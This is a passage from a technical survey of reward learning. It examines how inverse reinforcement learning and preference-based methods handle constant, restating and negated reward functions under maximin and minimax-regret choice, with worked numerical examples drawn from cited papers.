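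Lazzati and Metelli also prove that, before any data arrive, some policies are optimal in more of the box than others. Their environment has two states with two actions each. In state 1, the agent can stay or move to state 2. In state 2, both actions keep it there. A reward function consists of four numbers between −1 and 1, so the box has a volume of 16. If the box were split evenly among the four deterministic policies, each would be optimal in a volume of 4.

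As the discount factor approaches 1, only rewards the agent can collect forever affect which policy is optimal. The reward for moving drops out because the agent collects it at most once. The policy that stays in state 1 and would take the first action in state 2 is then optimal when staying gives at least as much reward as the first action in state 2, and that action gives at least as much as the second. Three numbers drawn independently and uniformly from the same range fall into a particular order with probability 1/6, so the policy is optimal in a volume of 16/6, or 8/3, instead of 4.

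Moving has the advantage because it gives the agent the better of two permanent rewards, while staying gives it only one. A designer who treats all rewards in the box as equally likely therefore assumes that the person will probably want to move. This assumption affects methods that average over the box. Lazzati and Metelli say only that it is unclear what bias the box introduces into worst-case methods, which ignore volume.

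Their replacement limits the value of the best policy from each state and the loss from each suboptimal action, instead of the rewards themselves. All deterministic policies then get equal volumes, though this may not hold when the agent moves to another environment. The zero reward satisfies both limits, so the new set doesn't exclude constants.

For an expert who behaves optimally, the mean of the feasible rewards in the set, after rescaling, is 1 for the action the expert took in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. In states the expert never visited, every action gets the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions. In visited states, this mean reward therefore just restates the expert's behaviour. In simulations where the directions of the arrow actions were reversed, the resulting policy still tended to replay the expert's actions. An agent that averages over the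 set can therefore end up with a degenerate reward, even when the set is even-handed.

### Bounded weights in practice

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, apply maximin to raw returns and normalize rewards only with a box, which keeps features between 0 and 1 and weights between −1 and 1. The set contains all weights in the box under which the expert earns a return within ε of the best possible. The box is simple, and they can compute the maximin policy in polynomial time.

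In one test, the expert moved around a 10-by-10 grid with four kinds of terrain. The agent then planned on a 50-by-50 grid with a fifth, unfamiliar kind, which it avoided completely. In a second test, an agent balancing a pole on a cart kept away from an unfamiliar block until it also received demonstrations from an expert who had learned with that block present.

They say that bounding the weights loses no generality. This is true if the set is already bounded, since the designer can scale down the whole set and ε by the same factor. But a demonstration on four terrains doesn't limit the weight of the fifth, so its worst value is the lowest the box allows. If that lower bound were −0.01 instead of −1, the agent would accept only a much shorter detour to avoid the fifth terrain.

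Constant rewards can do a great deal of harm here, some of them more than the zero reward. Suppose the task never ends and each state's features add up to 1, as they do when a single indicator marks the terrain. Setting all the weights to −1 then gives every policy the same return, which is also the lowest the box permits, so all policies tie in the worst case. In the experiment's grid, if reaching the goal cell ends the task, weights of −1 favour shorter routes and no longer give every policy the same return. But a designer who reused the method on an endless task could get no guidance from it.

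An example from Huang and colleagues also shows how a baseline would change the choice. An expert takes the top route, which returns 100 under one reward function and 70 under another. The bottom route returns 90 under both. With ε at 25, both reward functions are consistent with the expert's choice, and maximin picks the bottom route because its worst-case return is 90, compared with 70 for the top route. If returns are measured relative to the expert's, the top route scores zero under both functions and the bottom route scores −10 under the first, so maximin picks the top route, as the expert did.

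Adding 30 to the second function's returns also makes raw maximin switch to the top route. Minimax regret picks the bottom route with or without this change, because its maximum regret is 10, compared with 20 for the top route. The paper's choice of the bottom route is therefore sound if the two functions share a scale, but maximin picks that route only if the functions' zero points are set correctly.

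### Subtracting a reference policy

In learning from human preferences, the case for a baseline comes directly from the data. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the chance of preferring one trajectory to another depends on the difference between their rewards. Their method finds the reward function that fits the comparisons best and keeps every other one whose log-likelihood comes within a set margin of it. It then solves:

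max over π of [ min over R of ( J(π, R) − J(reference, R) ) ]

They explain that the subtraction is necessary because the comparisons can measure uncertainty only about differences in reward, not about a single trajectory's reward. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the term for the same reason.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference when training a language model's reward model. The reward model is trained to give low scores to the responses it would itself select, while still predicting people's preferences. Without a reference, training could lower those scores indefinitely by subtracting the same amount from every response's score, which wouldn't change the predicted preferences. The method therefore scores the selected responses relative to a fixed reference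 policy. On a summarisation task, choosing the best of several responses with the adjusted model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the ordinary reward model. This result supports the method as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the reference.

Any reference policy removes the arbitrary zero, but the choice of reference still matters. Zhan and colleagues generally recommend the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, note that developers typically use the language model as it was before preference training, which then has a reward of zero. Their method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty relative to the reference instead of searching a set of rewards. In one version, the result is with high probability at least as good as the reference, however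 little of the possible behaviour the data cover. This is a strong reason to choose a reference that is already acceptable. The drawback of using a reference is that, if the set includes a constant reward, the reference itself is always among the best choices.

One can also fix the zero without naming a policy. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) requires the reward weights to sum to zero and limits their overall size, so that the data can identify them. If each option has its own weight, this is the same as using random choice among the options as the baseline, and the only constant reward left in the set is zero. The constraint is convenient for estimation, but random choice is rarely a fallback that anyone would want.

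The limit on size is necessary even though comparisons carry information about scale. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. The third option has a 0.27 probability of winning that comparison. If it wins, the best-fitting reward function puts it infinitely far above the first, because a larger gap always makes the observed result more likely. Fixing one option's reward at zero, as they do, doesn't prevent this.

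A set of well-fitting rewards has the same problem. After that unlucky comparison, the set contains rewards that place the third option arbitrarily far above the first, but the data limit how far below the first they can place it. Minimax regret would then choose the third option because of a single answer.

### Fixing two outcomes

Researchers in economics and operations research have faced the same questions with utility functions, often defined over amounts of money. In preference robust optimization, a decision maker who is unsure of their own utility function chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected utility. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) traces worst-case choice over utilities back to work by Maccheroni. Armbruster and Delage later developed a general version. According to *Preference Elicitation and Robust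 Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018), they build the set of possible utility functions from general properties, such as preferring more to less or disliking risk, and from answers to pairwise comparisons.

*Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) requires every utility function to equal 0 at the lowest outcome and 1 at the highest, which fixes both the zero and the unit. Utilities then have the same meaning for every candidate function. For example, an outcome with a utility of 0.4 is exactly as good as a 40% chance of the highest outcome and a 60% chance of the lowest. The requirement excludes constant functions, which can't equal both 0 and 1, and any function that ranks the lowest outcome above the highest.

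All the candidates must agree on which of the two outcomes is better. This is easy with money, but the candidates in the three-plan example disagree about A and C. Fixing A at 1 and C at 0 turns the true returns into 1, 0.4 and 0. The rival prefers C to A, so its returns fit only if they are multiplied by a negative number, which reverses its ranking and gives 1, −0.5 and 0. The designer would have to leave the rival out or find two other outcomes that both candidates rank the same way.

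A utility function can also meet the condition and still be constant over every outcome the agent can choose. Suppose outcomes range from 0 to 100 dollars, but the available plans all pay between 10 and 40. A function that stays at 0 up to 40 dollars and then climbs to 1 satisfies both requirements and never decreases as the payoff rises. It gives every available plan a utility of zero, so maximin cannot rank them. Requiring risk aversion rules this function out. A risk-averse utility function with these endpoints must give x dollars a utility of at least x/100, so 40 dollars has a utility of at least 0.4.

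### Certainty equivalents

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva take a different route with cautious expected utility, which *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* (2022) discusses alongside Armbruster and Delage's approach. Instead of comparing utilities, they compare certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount of money that has the same utility as the lottery. For a lottery Z and a set of utility functions u, *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) gives the worst case as:

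min over u of u⁻¹( E[u(Z)] )

Suppose a lottery pays 0 or 100 dollars with equal probability. If utility equals the amount of money, the certainty equivalent is 50 dollars. If utility is the square root of the amount, the expected utility is 5 and the certainty equivalent is 25 dollars. With both functions in the set, the lottery's worst-case certainty equivalent is 25 dollars. Replacing √x with 1000√x + 7 still gives 25 dollars, because inverting the utility function undoes any shift or rescaling. The designer doesn't have to choose a zero or a unit for any candidate function, because the certainty equivalents are all in dollars.

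Constant utility functions cannot be included, because under them all sums of money are equally good, so no single amount is the certainty equivalent and the inverse doesn't exist. Shrinking a utility function towards a constant doesn't change its certainty equivalents, which avoids the problem that small rewards cause for raw maximin.

The negated function −√x has an inverse and also gives the lottery a certainty equivalent of 25 dollars, so adding it to the set would change nothing. But the rule prefers higher certainty equivalents, while someone with that utility function would want lower ones. The formula therefore needs a separate assumption that more money is better. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), which extends the idea beyond expected utility, makes this assumption by admitting only preferences that favour larger prizes.

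To use certainty equivalents for a robot's reward functions, a designer would need a good that plays the role of money. Every candidate reward function would have to assign more reward to larger amounts of this good, and for each outcome the robot could bring about, it would have to assign some amount exactly the same reward as the outcome. If one candidate assigns crossing lava less reward than every amount of the good, the crossing has no certainty equivalent under that candidate, and the rule cannot rank it.

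## Ruling out constant rewards

A constant reward fits optimal behaviour in any number of environments, so Amin and Singh handle this case in their definition of success. A method succeeds if it recovers every non-constant reward function, up to shifts and rescaling. If the person is indifferent between all outcomes, the method may return anything.

A method that always rejects constants is wrong about an indifferent person, but the mistake costs that person nothing. Every policy has the same return under their reward function, so the agent has zero regret whatever it does. More generally, regret under a reward function can't exceed the gap between its best and worst returns. If a designer discards every function whose returns span less than 0.1, and one of them turns out to be true, the agent loses at most 0.1. (This assumes that the candidates' units are comparable.)

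Excluding constant rewards matters for maximin because they cap every plan's worst case. It also matters for methods that select a single reward function from the feasible set, since they may return a constant. It does not matter for minimax regret.

### Constants that vary from state to state

A reward function can vary between states and still give every policy the same return. Suppose every action in one group of states leads to a second group, and every action there leads back. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that adding c to the rewards in the first group and subtracting c/γ from those in the second leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. If all rewards were zero before this change, an agent that begins in the first group now collects c, then −c/γ, which becomes −c after discounting by γ. These rewards cancel, as does every later pair, so every policy has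 a return of zero.

Constant rewards belong to a larger family of rewards that give every policy the same return. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) prove in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ doesn't change the optimal policy, whatever number Φ assigns to each state. In a task that never ends, using this term alone as the reward gives every policy a return of −Φ(starting state), because the other terms cancel. To detect such rewards, a designer therefore has to compare the returns of different policies, since the rewards themselves can vary from one transition to the next.

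### Requiring a strict preference

The oldest remedy assumes that the person did not merely do as well as possible but did better than the alternatives. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward function that most separates the observed policy from others. Let gap(s, a) be the difference in expected value between the state that the person's action leads to from s and the state that action a leads to, if the person's policy is followed from then on. Ng and Russell solve:

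maximise Σₛ [ min over other actions a of gap(s, a) ] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to gap(s, a) ≥ 0 and |R(s)| ≤ Rmax

The limit Rmax stops the gaps from growing without bound. The λ term favours small rewards and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, encourages reward functions that are zero in all but a few states.

Zero reward scores zero, so any function with a positive score beats it. Both terms grow in proportion to R, so scaling R up cannot make a negative score positive. If λ is too large, no function has a positive score, and the zero reward has the highest score.

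In the three-plan example, suppose the person picks A and Rmax is 10. The score is A's lead over the next best plan, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards:

| λ | Winning rewards for A, B, C |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 10, −10, −10 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 10, 0, 0 |
| Above 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first two rows reflect only that A was chosen. They rank B and C as equally bad, although B is worth 4 under the true reward function and C is worth 0. Maximising the margin has therefore replaced the constant reward with another degenerate reward.

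A designer who wants a set of candidate reward functions can require a margin without maximising it. Komanduru and Honorio require every gap to be at least 1, then pick the reward function with the smallest total size. The margin requirement alone excludes all constant rewards, including a reward of 1 everywhere, which banning only R = 0 would allow.

Some behaviour can be explained only by a constant reward. Suppose a person can move between two rooms but always stays in the one they start in. If rewards depend only on the room, the two rooms must be equally good, so no reward function satisfies the strict requirement. This failure is a useful warning, since the person may be indifferent, or moving may have a drawback that the designer left out. If rewards can depend on actions, the designer gets no such warning, because the restating reward always satisfies the requirement.

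When the margin is small, the method also needs a lot of data. For n states and k actions, Komanduru and Honorio show that the number of samples needed to estimate how actions lead to states grows with n² log(nk)/m², where m is a margin that some reward function achieves when its absolute rewards add up to 1. In one of their tests, with five states, five actions and m at about 0.0032, this formula gives roughly eight million samples, before constant factors. They generated 30 random problems at each of two sizes and checked whether the learned reward function made the demonstrated policy optimal under the true transition probabilities. With enough samples, the strict version succeeded almost every time, and Ng and Russell's succeeded far less often. However, a strict margin was achievable in every test problem.

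Maximum margin planning applies a margin to whole policies. Its loss function depends on how often a policy visits each state, and Arora and Doshi note that zero reward cannot minimise this function.

Contradictory answers cause problems for all of these methods. If someone prefers A to B on one occasion and B to A on another, no reward function satisfies both answers with a strict gap. If the designer allows ties, A and B have to tie. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, point out that minimising the error over conflicting answers can lead to zero reward. They allow some slack in each comparison, but any positive slack allows constant rewards again. In their experiment with comparisons, they set the slack to −0.01, so the preferred course of events had to score at least 0.01 higher. They could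 do this because their simulated evaluators always preferred the better one.

### Assuming that indifferent people choose at random

A noisy-choice model allows for contradictory choices. It also predicts that an indifferent person will choose each option equally often, so evidence against a constant reward can accumulate if a person chooses some options more often than others.

Suppose the true reward function gives the better of two options a 73% chance of being chosen, which corresponds to a difference of 1 in βR. A constant gives it 50%. Each answer in line with the true reward function multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.73/0.5, or 1.46. Each answer against it multiplies them by 0.27/0.5, or 0.54. The average change in the logarithm of the odds is:

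0.73 ln 1.46 + 0.27 ln 0.54 ≈ 0.11

Reaching odds of 100 to 1 requires ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which takes about 42 comparisons on average. After 42 comparisons, there is still about an 8% chance that the answers together favour the constant.

Weaker preferences take longer to detect because, for small differences, the evidence from each comparison grows with the square of the difference. If the difference in βR is 0.1, the person chooses the better option 52.5% of the time, and reaching 100 to 1 takes about 3,700 comparisons.

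If a designer builds the set using Zhan and colleagues' log-likelihood margin and chooses a margin of 4.6 nats, about 40 comparisons are typically enough to exclude the constant reward when preferences are as strong as in the first example.

The argument is weakest in assuming that indifferent people choose at random. An indifferent person who always picks the option on the left will seem to strongly prefer the better option if it is usually on the left. Randomising the order solves this, but it doesn't help if the person always picks the longer answer and the better answer is usually longer.

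Regularised inverse reinforcement learning builds a similar assumption into the definition of optimal behaviour. The person maximises the expected discounted sum of R − Ω(π), where Ω is a penalty on the policy's choice probabilities in each state. The most common penalty, negative entropy, is larger for more predictable choices. Jeon and colleagues explain that if Ω is strongly convex, each reward function has exactly one optimal policy. With the entropy penalty, the optimal policy under a constant reward is to choose uniformly at random, so a constant reward can't explain any other behaviour.

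But another degenerate reward fits perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that one can estimate the person's policy and set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. The exponentials of these rewards sum to 1 in every state, so every state has a value of log 1, or zero. Future states then make no difference, so the optimal policy gives each action its original probability.

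This works well for a single choice. With β at 0.5, the person picks A, B and C with probabilities of about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.06, −3.06 and −5.06, so A leads B by 3 and C by 5, exactly half the true differences of 6 and 10. We can infer how much better A is only because the person sometimes picks B or C by mistake.

In a longer task, the log probability of an action also reflects everything the person expects to follow from it. If someone turns left because the kitchen is on the left, this reward function rewards them for turning left. It would still reward turning left if the kitchen moved, so it only encodes their behaviour.

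### Nearly constant and sparse rewards

A prior can also exclude constant rewards. Ramachandran and Amir combine prior knowledge with a person's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. If the prior is a smooth density, exactly constant functions have zero probability from the start, but nearly constant ones still have some probability. For example, if the rewards for three plans are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, there is a 0.7% chance that all three are within 0.1 of each other.

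This hardly affects an agent that averages over the distribution, but maximin ignores probabilities. If the set contains every function with a positive density, it contains nearly constant ones, which can lead to worse choices than true constants. In the example with true returns of 10, 4 and 0, adding a candidate with a constant return of −1 makes all three options tie under maximin. If the candidate's returns are instead −1, −1 and −0.99, these become the worst cases, and maximin picks C, giving up 10 under the true reward function to gain 0.01 under the candidate.

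Taking the worst case over a random sample makes this less likely, especially with many options. With ten plans instead of three, the chance that all the rewards are within 0.1 of each other is about 2 in 100 billion. This protection would vanish if the designer searched the whole set for the worst case instead of sampling.

A designer can instead require a minimum difference between the best and worst returns. This rules out nearly constant functions but not sparse ones, which are zero almost everywhere. If one plan out of ten earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the function has a large range but does not distinguish among the other nine plans.

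A minimum range is harder to justify when the rationality coefficient, β, is unknown. Someone who picks the better option 52.5% of the time may care very little and answer carefully, with a reward difference of 0.1 and β at 1, or care ten times as much and answer carelessly, with a difference of 1 and β at 0.1. Discarding the first possibility risks a regret of 0.1, while acting as though the person didn't care risks a regret of 1. If they pick each option exactly half the time, we can't tell from their choices whether they are indifferent or completely inattentive.

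The designer can fix the range of every candidate reward at 1 and let β account for any randomness. This treats indifferent people as inattentive, so their answers rule out few candidates and the set stays large. Questions with known answers can help distinguish indifference from inattention. If the person gets 95% of those right, carelessness is a poor explanation for 52.5% on the others, unless the others are more confusing.

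### Comparing the demonstrator with a worse policy

A designer who knows of a policy worse than the demonstrator's can use it to exclude constants. The 2024 method from Kim and colleagues picks a feasible reward function by solving:

max over R of [ J(demonstrator, R) − J(comparison, R) ]

A constant reward scores zero, so any function that separates the two policies scores higher. Kim and colleagues suggest comparing against uniformly random choice, since it is unlikely to be optimal unless all actions are equally good. Because returns are linear in the rewards, the problem can be solved as a linear programme.

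The result depends on the comparison used. In the three-plan example, rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the person picks A. Comparing with random choice gives A, B and C rewards of 1, −1 and −1, which restates the person's choice. Comparing with C fixes A at 1 and C at −1 but leaves B's reward open, so the winners include the true reward function, rescaled to 1, −0.2 and −1.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on random tasks with ten states and two actions, where the first action always earns 1 and the second 0.9. The demonstrator takes the better action only 52% of the time and earns 0.952 on average, compared with 0.95 for random choice. By the likelihood calculation above, it would take about 5,800 choices, or nearly 290 of the experiment's 20-step demonstrations, to reach odds of 100 to 1 that this demonstrator isn't choosing at random.

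Over 200 runs at each sample size, the linear programme generally came closer to optimal behaviour than a maximum-likelihood method. Adding comparisons between courses of events improved the results, more so when the comparisons included the strength of the simulated evaluators' preferences. A tighter limit on how far the demonstrator could fall short of the optimum also helped, but the limit can't be zero, because a demonstrator who mixes both actions in every state is exactly optimal only if the actions are equally good.

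The results show that the method can find a useful reward function when the true one is nearly constant, but not that it avoids restating behaviour. The true reward function gives reward for the first action itself, wherever the agent is, so a function that restated the demonstrator's more frequent choice would get a perfect score.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to groups of people who each make mistakes. The designer sets a tolerance for each demonstrator, and a reward function is feasible if every demonstrator's return is within their tolerance of the best possible return. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, which rules out a reward function that is zero everywhere but still allows an equal reward for every action in every state. The method then picks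 the feasible function with the largest gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy.

In one experiment, agents crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could teleport them to other cells. In the first version, each new demonstrator knew how to use one more portal than the last. In the second, each knew how to use only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the learned reward function, averaged over 20 maps, so lower is better.

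| Version and method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing knowledge, maximum likelihood | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum likelihood | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version is more impressive because no demonstrator comes close to optimal behaviour. But a constant reward would get a perfect score of zero on this measure, since the optimal policy never falls short under it. The comparison with the baseline keeps the method from returning a constant here, but a reader could not detect one from the scores alone.

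The other experiment doesn't have this problem. A small language model learned to score answers to arithmetic questions that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The test was whether the model scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. A constant reward would succeed half the time, with ties split evenly. The feasible-set method succeeded 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. Maximum likelihood averaged 32.3%, which is worse than a constant reward.

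This happened because answers that are common in the data have higher likelihood, and most of the demonstrators' answers were wrong. For any given call, only one of the five demonstrators is right, and the other four write "unknown". The baseline in this experiment always writes "unknown". Subtracting it leaves a weight of +0.2 on the correct call and −0.2 on "unknown", so the shared mistake now counts against an answer. A baseline that matches the demonstrators' mistakes this well would be hard to find outside an experiment.

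### Turning the comparison into a condition

These methods select one reward function, but worst-case choice requires a set of them. Kim and colleagues also describe two conditions that shrink the feasible set without reducing it to one function.

The first condition requires that any action no demonstrator took be worse than the best available action by at least a margin δ. A policy that spends a share q of its time on such actions must fall short of the optimum by at least δq minus the smallest tolerance. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so the condition excludes constant rewards if δq exceeds that tolerance for some policy. With a tolerance of 0.1, the value in both experiments, a small δ may exclude nothing. A large δ makes the agent avoid everything the demonstrators didn't try, including actions that would have been better.

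The second condition uses known differences between demonstrators. If the first demonstrator is better than the second by at least 0.1, and the second is better than the third by at least 0.2, every admitted function must have a range of at least 0.3. This excludes both constant and nearly constant functions, but it requires someone to judge how much better each demonstrator is, as well as which is better.

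The same kind of condition works for the three plans without any demonstration. The true reward function and the rival differ on A, but both put B above C, by 4 under the true function and by 1 under the rival. A designer who is confident of this can admit only functions under which B returns at least 1 more than C. The true function and the rival both pass. Constant functions fail, as do the candidate with returns of −1, −1 and −0.99 and the negated reward, under which C is better than B. A function that restates a choice of B, with returns of 0, 1 and 0, would still pass.

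## Ruling out negated rewards

A designer who knows that a person's choices favour higher reward can easily rule out a negated reward. If the person always picks the better plan, a single choice of A over C excludes −R.

Noisy choices take a little longer. Suppose the person picks the better of two options 73% of the time. Under −R they would pick that option only 27% of the time, so each answer in line with R multiplies the odds of R against −R by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. Each answer against R divides the odds by the same number. The average change in the logarithm of the odds is:

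(0.73 − 0.27) × ln 2.7 ≈ 0.46

Reaching odds of 100 to 1 against −R requires 4.6 nats of evidence, which takes about 10 comparisons on average. Excluding a constant reward took 42. After 10 comparisons, there is a 3% chance that most answers favour −R and a 7% chance of a tie. If the person picks the better option only 52.5% of the time, the designer needs about 920 comparisons.

Excluding −R doesn't exclude rewards that reverse only part of R's ranking. For example, returns of 10, −4 and 0 for A, B and C also put A above C, but they reverse R's ranking of B and C. The comparisons therefore have to involve every feature whose sign matters.

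The calculation also assumes that the better option is the one that gets 73% of the choices. If the designer doesn't know that, no number of answers provides evidence for R over −R.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann work without that knowledge. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. They assume the agent already knows the person's whole policy π, so it can learn nothing more by watching. A pair is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

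Three compatible pairs, all mentioned earlier, can be defined using only π: zero reward with a fixed habit, the restating reward with a greedy planner, and the negated restating reward with a planner that greedily minimizes reward.

The last pair comes from negating both the planner and the reward, which can be done to any pair. The negated planner does with R what the original planner does with −R, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) is compatible whenever (p, R) is. Someone who wants high returns under R and gets what they want will pick A. So will someone who wants high returns under −R and always does the worst thing for themselves. Watching them in more environments doesn't distinguish them, because the two pairs predict the same choice everywhere.

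### Odds that never move

The noisy-choice model has the same symmetry, because (−b)(−R) = bR, where b is the rationality coefficient. Suppose the designer thinks b has a 90% chance of being 0.5 and a 10% chance of being −0.5, and considers R and −R equally likely. The person then picks plan A.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of picking A | After one choice of A | After many choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
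| b = 0.5, reward R | 45% | 94.6% | 89.4% | 90% |
| b = 0.5, reward −R | 45% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| b = −0.5, reward R | 5% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| b = −0.5, reward −R | 5% | 94.6% | 9.9% | 10% |

The data quickly eliminate the two middle rows, but the odds between the first and last rows stay at their initial 9 to 1. The designer's final confidence in R is the same as their initial confidence that the person's choices favour higher reward.

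A 90% probability on R is enough for an agent that maximises expected return, because R outweighs −R in the average. Maximin ignores the probabilities, so −R does as much damage at 10% as at 50%. To prevent this under maximin, the designer has to exclude negative values of b or discard every hypothesis whose probability falls below some cutoff. The cutoff only works here if the designer's initial probability that b is negative was below it.

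### Whether simplicity can break the tie

When two explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann examine this remedy, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. This length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair is the shortest. They therefore consider only languages in which a few basic operations have short programs, such as applying a planner to a reward function or negating both. Let c be the most that these operations, in the combinations below, can add to a pair's length.

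1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that is compatible with the person's policy.
2. Apply p to R, which produces π.
3. Build any of the three degenerate pairs from π.
4. The result is at most c longer than the simplest pair.

So the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest. Negating both parts of (p, R) adds at most c to the pair's length, and negating them again restores the original, so the lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c.

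If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability and c is 10 bits, the prior odds between a pair and its negation can't exceed 1,024 to 1. These odds may also favour the wrong pair. Suppose someone always walks around lava. They could be maximising reward, with lava worth −1, or minimising reward, with lava worth +1. The second explanation could be shorter because it doesn't need the minus sign.

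Changing the measure of complexity doesn't solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting running time as well as length, since the restating reward looks slow to use because the greedy planner has to run the policy once for each action it compares. But a planner that can read the reward function's code could recognise this form and run the policy only once. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the first pair in some states and the second in the rest. It also wouldn't exclude negations, because −p is about as complex as p and −R about as complex as R.

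### The objection from physics

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to contain many such details.

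The main objection to this argument is that a complex pair can still be the simplest explanation, because a person's behaviour is complex too. If that behaviour results from wants and biases, the shortest program for π might work by computing p(R). Every degenerate pair contains π, so each would then be slightly longer than the true pair, and choosing the simplest pair would give the true one.

Another part of the objection is that the same reasoning would discredit simplicity in physics. Physics explains events by initial conditions and laws, so a degenerate theory could start from an empty universe and have a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Physicists don't take such theories seriously, and relying on simplicity seems to work well for them.

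This is a fair criticism of the conjecture. The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly the simplest, but the true pair could be simpler still. However, the objection doesn't rule out the true pair's negation, which is at most c longer even if the true pair is the simplest of all.

Choosing between R and −R matters in a way that choosing between mirror-image physical theories does not. If we called electrons positive and protons negative, and adjusted every law to match, physicists would lose nothing, because both versions predict the same experimental results. R and −R also predict the same behaviour, but an agent that maximises one does the opposite of an agent that maximises the other. The forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance* draws a similar distinction. Treating something as a rational agent can be a way to predict what it will do, but a designer who wants to satisfy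 someone's preferences needs to know what those preferences are.

Asking people what they want doesn't rule out negated rewards on its own. People say things like "I should be exercising instead of watching television", which separates what they want from what they do. But speech is also behaviour, so the negated planner covers it. A person who always acts against their own interests might also always say the opposite of what they want. To use such statements, the designer has to assume that people usually tell the truth about their wants. This assumption is reasonable, but the designer can't learn it from the statements alone.

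### Assuming that people choose what they want

Any way of excluding −R therefore needs a sign anchor, an assumption or trusted piece of data that identifies which of the two rewards is meant. For the three plans, the best an agent can do against R and −R without an anchor is an expected regret of 5, half the range. With an anchor, it picks A and has a regret of 0 if the anchor is right and 10 if it is wrong. An anchor with a 1% chance of being wrong reduces the expected regret from 5 to 0.1 but raises the worst possible regret from 5 to 10.

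The most common way to rule out negated rewards is to assume that the rationality coefficient is positive. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), developers who train language models on human comparisons typically go further and treat it as a known constant. If the coefficient is actually negative, the designer infers the negated reward function. For example, a person with reward function R and a coefficient of −0.5 picks plan C 88% of the time. A designer who assumes +0.5 infers −R, and the agent then carries out C.

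Few people consistently choose what they least want, though swapped buttons would have the same effect. Reversals limited to some types of prompts are more likely. Someone might judge arithmetic well but always prefer the more confident of two medical answers, even when it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that one annotator may be very reliable on some types of prompts and much less so on others. A single positive coefficient for each person doesn't allow for such differences.

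Horter and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a cognitive bias probably affected each answer, and they adjust each comparison's coefficient so that suspect comparisons count for less. But if the coefficient stays above zero, an answer that a bias has reversed still counts in the wrong direction.

The assumption can also fail to determine the sign of the reward for a perfectly rational person. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. He probably doesn't, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and Alice is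 rational under both because her belief about Bob's cards differs between the two cases.

A designer who knew what Alice believed could tell whether she wanted money or wanted to flatter Bob. Watching her play a hand in which she already knows Bob's cards would help for the same reason. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest examining how she makes her decision. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, this suggests she wants money. If she judges Bob's behaviour and calls when her chances are poor, this suggests she wants to flatter him. This method works only if the designer knows what the parts of her decision procedure stand for, which is much harder with a brain than with labelled computer code.

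### Goods that everyone wants more of

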